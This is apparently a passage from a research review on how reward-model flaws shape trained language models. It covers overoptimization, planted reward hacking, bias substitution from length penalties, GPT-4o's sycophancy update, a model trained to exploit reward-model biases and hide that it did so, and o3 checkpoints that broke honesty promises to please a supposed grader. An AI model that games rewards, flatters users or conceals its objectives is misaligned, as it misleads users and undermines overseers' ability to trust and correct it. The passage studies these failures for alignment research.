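| 0.2 | 68.7% | 31.1% | 0.2% | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 44.8% | 55.2% | 0.0% | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 9.9% | 90.1% | 0.0% | 1.18 | 0.82 |

An error of $\varepsilon$ in one answer's score multiplies that answer's odds against each of the others by $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$. Here the error is 0.4, so the factor is about 1.5 when $\beta$ is 1 and nearly 3,000 when $\beta$ is 0.05. With correct scores, the careful answer's probability in the last row would have been 99.7 per cent.

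Training helps at first because it removes vague answers, to which the reward model correctly gives low scores. After that, the average score by the designers' standard falls while the average score from the reward model continues to rise. Real training stops short of the best policy and changes many answers at once, so the formula is only a guide.

### Overoptimization and what followed

Researchers call this rise and fall overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the best-known curves in 2022, after training language models against learned reward models and tracking a separate measure of quality. Later work showed that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicts how good the trained policy will be. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) cites a comparison in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy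 under PPO, and a proof that a low average error does not generally guarantee a good policy. The example shows why. On the starting model's answers, the average error is only 0.04 points because the confident answer is rare.

In more recent experiments, researchers plant the flaw themselves, so they know what it is. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on scores from a language-model judge. They added 0.5 to the score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, which was particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a set format. They tried each feature on instruction-following tasks and medical questions.

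In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus while the first judge's score levelled off or fell. It did not learn to do so in the other two, where the bonus rewarded blessings in instruction-following and the format in medical answers. Someone who knew the reward exactly and predicted exploitation in those two runs would have been wrong, at least for training of that length.

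For the other six runs, the researchers looked at the first 60 training steps, before any exploitation. They divided the odds that a successful answer had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did.

| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
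| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The policy exploited a feature sooner when the feature correlated with success. There were only six runs, but the order was the same in both tasks and held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. The policy's abilities also mattered. When simply asked for the format, the model produced it only 66 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features. Use of the format also spread unusually slowly once exploitation had begun.

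The model scored 42.8 on the HealthBench medical benchmark before this training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

### Habits that the reward never scored

A habit can also spread without any bonus. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this happens with an equation that George Price introduced in evolutionary biology. If $s(x,y)$ measures some trait of an answer and $T_t$ is its average at training step $t$, then

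$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \text{Cov}(\omega_t, s), \qquad \omega_t(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$$

A trait becomes more common if training makes the answers that have it more likely, for whatever reason. Suppose only the careful answer in the earlier example ends with a joke, and jokes don't affect the reward model's score. With $\beta$ at 1, the share of answers with a joke still rises from 60 to 72.1 per cent. An auditor who deleted the joke and compared the scores would find no difference.

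Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Prompts included a suggestion from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When the suggestions were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or were absent, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training. The equation's estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

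An audit of this reward would have revealed no flaw, because the reward depended only on correctness. But on the training questions, following the suggestion earned more reward than guessing, because the suggestion was right half the time and each question had four options. This is the same problem as in CoinRun, with the suggestion in place of the wall.

The equation also worked for features inside the policy. The researchers tracked 15 sparse-autoencoder features while a 2-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, mostly within the first five steps, and features that correlated negatively became less active. But the equation requires the probabilities from the next checkpoint, so it explains past changes and cannot forecast a whole training run.

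### Correcting one bias and creating another

Developers who find a bias usually try to remove it, for example by subtracting points for length. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this can shift the policy towards a different bias, a failure they call reward bias substitution.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on scores from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, minus a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs for each penalty. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer came with higher stated confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72 to 65 per cent.

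Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which adds words and already tends to be penalized by reward models. That fits the rise in confidence but may not explain all of the much larger fall in accuracy, since shorter answers also give a small model fewer words in which to work out a fact. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so developers who relied on that test would have missed the damage.

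Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing the best policy before and after each one. They ask whether the true reward, meaning what the designers want, went up or down, and whether any other unwanted feature changed.

| True reward | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effective change | Neutral substitution |
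| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty was a harmful substitution. How a correction is classified can also depend on the data used to estimate it, since the same method may succeed with one dataset and overcorrect with another.

### Why audit scores cannot certify a correction

Developers normally check a correction on a fixed set of answers, the audit distribution. The policy then trains on its own answers, which may combine features differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution, even one that uses the true reward, can always distinguish a successful mitigation from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection.

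The proof constructs cases that look identical in the audit but have different outcomes. Suppose that answers vary in length $\phi_1$, confidence $\phi_2$ and quality $\phi_3$. The true reward is $w\phi_3$, and the reward model computes

$$r = a\phi_1 + b\phi_2 + w\phi_3$$

The correction removes $a\phi_1$. If the starting model's features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the optimal-policy formula shifts their averages by $\Sigma c/\beta$, where $c$ lists the reward's three coefficients. Removing $a\phi_1$ therefore changes the averages by

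$$\Delta\phi_2 = -\frac{\Sigma_{12}\,a}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta\phi_3 = -\frac{\Sigma_{13}\,a}{\beta}$$

Both changes depend on how length varies with the other features in the starting model's answers. The audit set can stay exactly the same while those relationships differ. With $a$, $w$ and $\beta$ all equal to 1 and each feature's variance also 1, four starting models give four outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
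|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but audit scores may still be useful evidence in practice. It also assumes that the audit answers don't come from the starting model. If they did, the audit would include the correlations in the table, and in this simple case anyone could calculate the outcome. With real text, the answers that matter most after training may be too rare to appear in a sample from the starting model.

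A second theorem shows that measuring the true reward and the other features on the policies' own answers, before and after the correction, is enough to tell the outcomes apart. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. It is hard to apply in practice because someone has to measure true quality and decide which features to track, and it does not cover untracked features.

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on removing biases and found that none reported enough to certify success. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of them came from retests by Lamparth and colleagues. Another 12 reported better policies but did not track other unwanted features. The remaining 13 did not measure whether the policy's true reward improved. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence. The standard for certifying success is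 demanding, and many of the methods may well work.

A good audit score can mislead, as one retest of a length correction shows. The correction estimates how reward varies with length across a dataset and subtracts that trend. On the AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But that figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas a policy's answers compete only with other answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before.

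Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing against the corrected reward before trusting it, using at least two different starting models. They advise reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness, along with the scale of the rewards, which a correction can change. A short training run would be enough, as would best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks one. In the three-answer example, best-of-16 would select the flawed confident answer 81 per cent of the time, so the error would be obvious without any training.

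### Two habits that OpenAI traced to reward signals

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes this to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

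Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but a combination can still go wrong. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while user ratings give them 0 and 1. If the signals are weighted 0.9 and 0.1, the candid answer gets the higher combined reward, 0.90 to 0.82. Changing the weights to 0.8 and 0.2 puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.84 to 0.80. Neither signal has changed, so only an audit of the combined reward would detect the reversal.

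OpenAI tested the policy, but not specifically for sycophancy. Behavioural evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment, and the company published no experiment that retrained the model without the user-rating signal.

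The later investigation of ChatGPT's goblins had more direct evidence about the reward. The reward signal OpenAI identified was meant to encourage the "Nerdy" personality, and it favoured the creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company checked. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI's comparisons did not change one word at a time, so it is unclear whether the reward favoured the creatures or something that came with them, such as playful metaphors.

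Only answers given under the Nerdy prompt received the reward, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. OpenAI suggests that later training made this spread worse by reusing the model's own answers as examples. An audit could have predicted more mentions of goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but not how far they would spread.

This limits methods that work backwards from a bad answer to the reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) looks for the preference data responsible for an unsatisfactory answer. The method assumes that if the policy wrote the answer, the reward model must have scored it highly, and searches for human comparisons whose features combine to match the answer's. It then makes the reward model unlearn those comparisons and fine-tunes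 the policy. The assumption is reasonable when training has made an answer much more common, but it fails if the starting model already wrote the answer often or the behaviour spread from other prompts.

### Whether the policy pursues the reward

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that training on a reward does not necessarily produce a policy whose goal is reward. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust weights. This strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that computation need not represent reward. On this view, an audit of the reward model shows what training selects for, but not what the resulting policy aims at.

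In a simple example from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an agent earns reward by picking up trash, and training strengthens a circuit that makes it grab trash whenever trash is near. Training could equally strengthen a circuit that favours whatever action the agent believes will earn a high reward. Both circuits lead to the same reward in training. If the reward changed and the agent learned of it, only the second circuit would lead the agent to act differently straight away.

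Researchers at Anthropic built a policy of the second kind for the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model on invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit many of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Four teams of people then tried to find the model's hidden objective.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The supposed biases of reward models included rewarding film recommendations, chocolate in recipes and needless decimal places. The researchers left five biases out of the preference training, but that training still made the model exploit them more, because it had learned from earlier training text that reward models favoured these features. The rewards used in preference training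 never covered the five biases, so an audit of those rewards could not have predicted the change.

After further training in concealment, the model almost never mentioned the biases under automated questioning. Sheshadri and colleagues did find a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active where the model exploited several different biases, and also on the invented documents. The evidence for its role is limited, because it also responds to chemistry and technology, and they did not test suppressing it. The experiment shows that a policy can pursue what it believes reward models favour, but the researchers trained it to do so, and the experiment does not show that ordinary training has this result.

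In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for the same tendency in models not trained to have it. They accept Turner's point that a policy can earn high rewards without representing reward. They call a policy reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

To measure whose preference a model follows, the researchers fine-tune two copies of it on invented documents that make opposite claims. One copy reads that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the other copy reads the reverse. The documents include both preferences because a model that learned only the grader's might infer that users shared it. The researchers then compare how the two copies behave to see whose preference the model follows. When they tested the method on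 models they had trained to please a known party, it identified that party correctly.

They applied it to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a coding task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
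|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints also followed the grader's supposed preferences on code style more strongly, while their choices between other parties changed comparatively little. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained in reward hacking shifted 86 points towards the grader, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

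These results are compatible with Turner's argument, which leaves open what a policy learns, but they are strong evidence against the stronger claim some readers take from it, that policies will not aim at reward. The o3 checkpoints lacked the safety training of a released model, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They expect the tendency to grow because tracking the grader works in many different environments. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough.

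### Using a reward audit to predict behaviour

The optimal-policy formula offers a way to turn an audit into a forecast. As the penalty weakens, the average level of a feature $s$ in the best policy's answers to a prompt changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]}{d(1/\beta)} = \text{Cov}_{\pi^*}(r,s)$$

A developer can therefore sample several answers to each prompt from the starting model, score them with the complete reward, and see which features go along with high scores. In the three-answer example, the covariance between the reward and being the confident answer starts at 0.048. The forecast is therefore a rise of 4.8 percentage points by the time $\beta$ reaches 1, and the actual rise is 4.7. But the careful answer also starts with a positive covariance, 0.168, and its share eventually falls to 9.9 per cent. The forecast is good only early in training, so the developer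 needs to repeat it on later checkpoints.

The covariance would reveal a joke that merely accompanied careful answers, while a counterfactual pair would show that the joke itself didn't affect the reward. A developer needs the first result to predict the habit and the second to decide whether changing how the reward model scores jokes would help. A written rubric like ARGO's describes what a reward model favours, so it could easily leave out such a habit.

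A reward audit predicts the trained policy's behaviour most reliably when the preference it finds concerns answers the policy already writes fairly often and persists in the combined reward. Even then, as *Behavioral Canaries* showed, it predicts the direction of a change better than its size. An audit that finds no preference is weaker evidence, since the arithmetic models learned to follow wrong suggestions even though their reward had no flaw.

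Developers also need to examine the policy after any correction to the reward, and on prompts unlike those in training. If the policy is reward-seeking, they need to know what it believes about its grader. Those beliefs may differ from what the grader actually rewards, and may not appear in the policy's written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which is direct evidence that the policy was using that representation.
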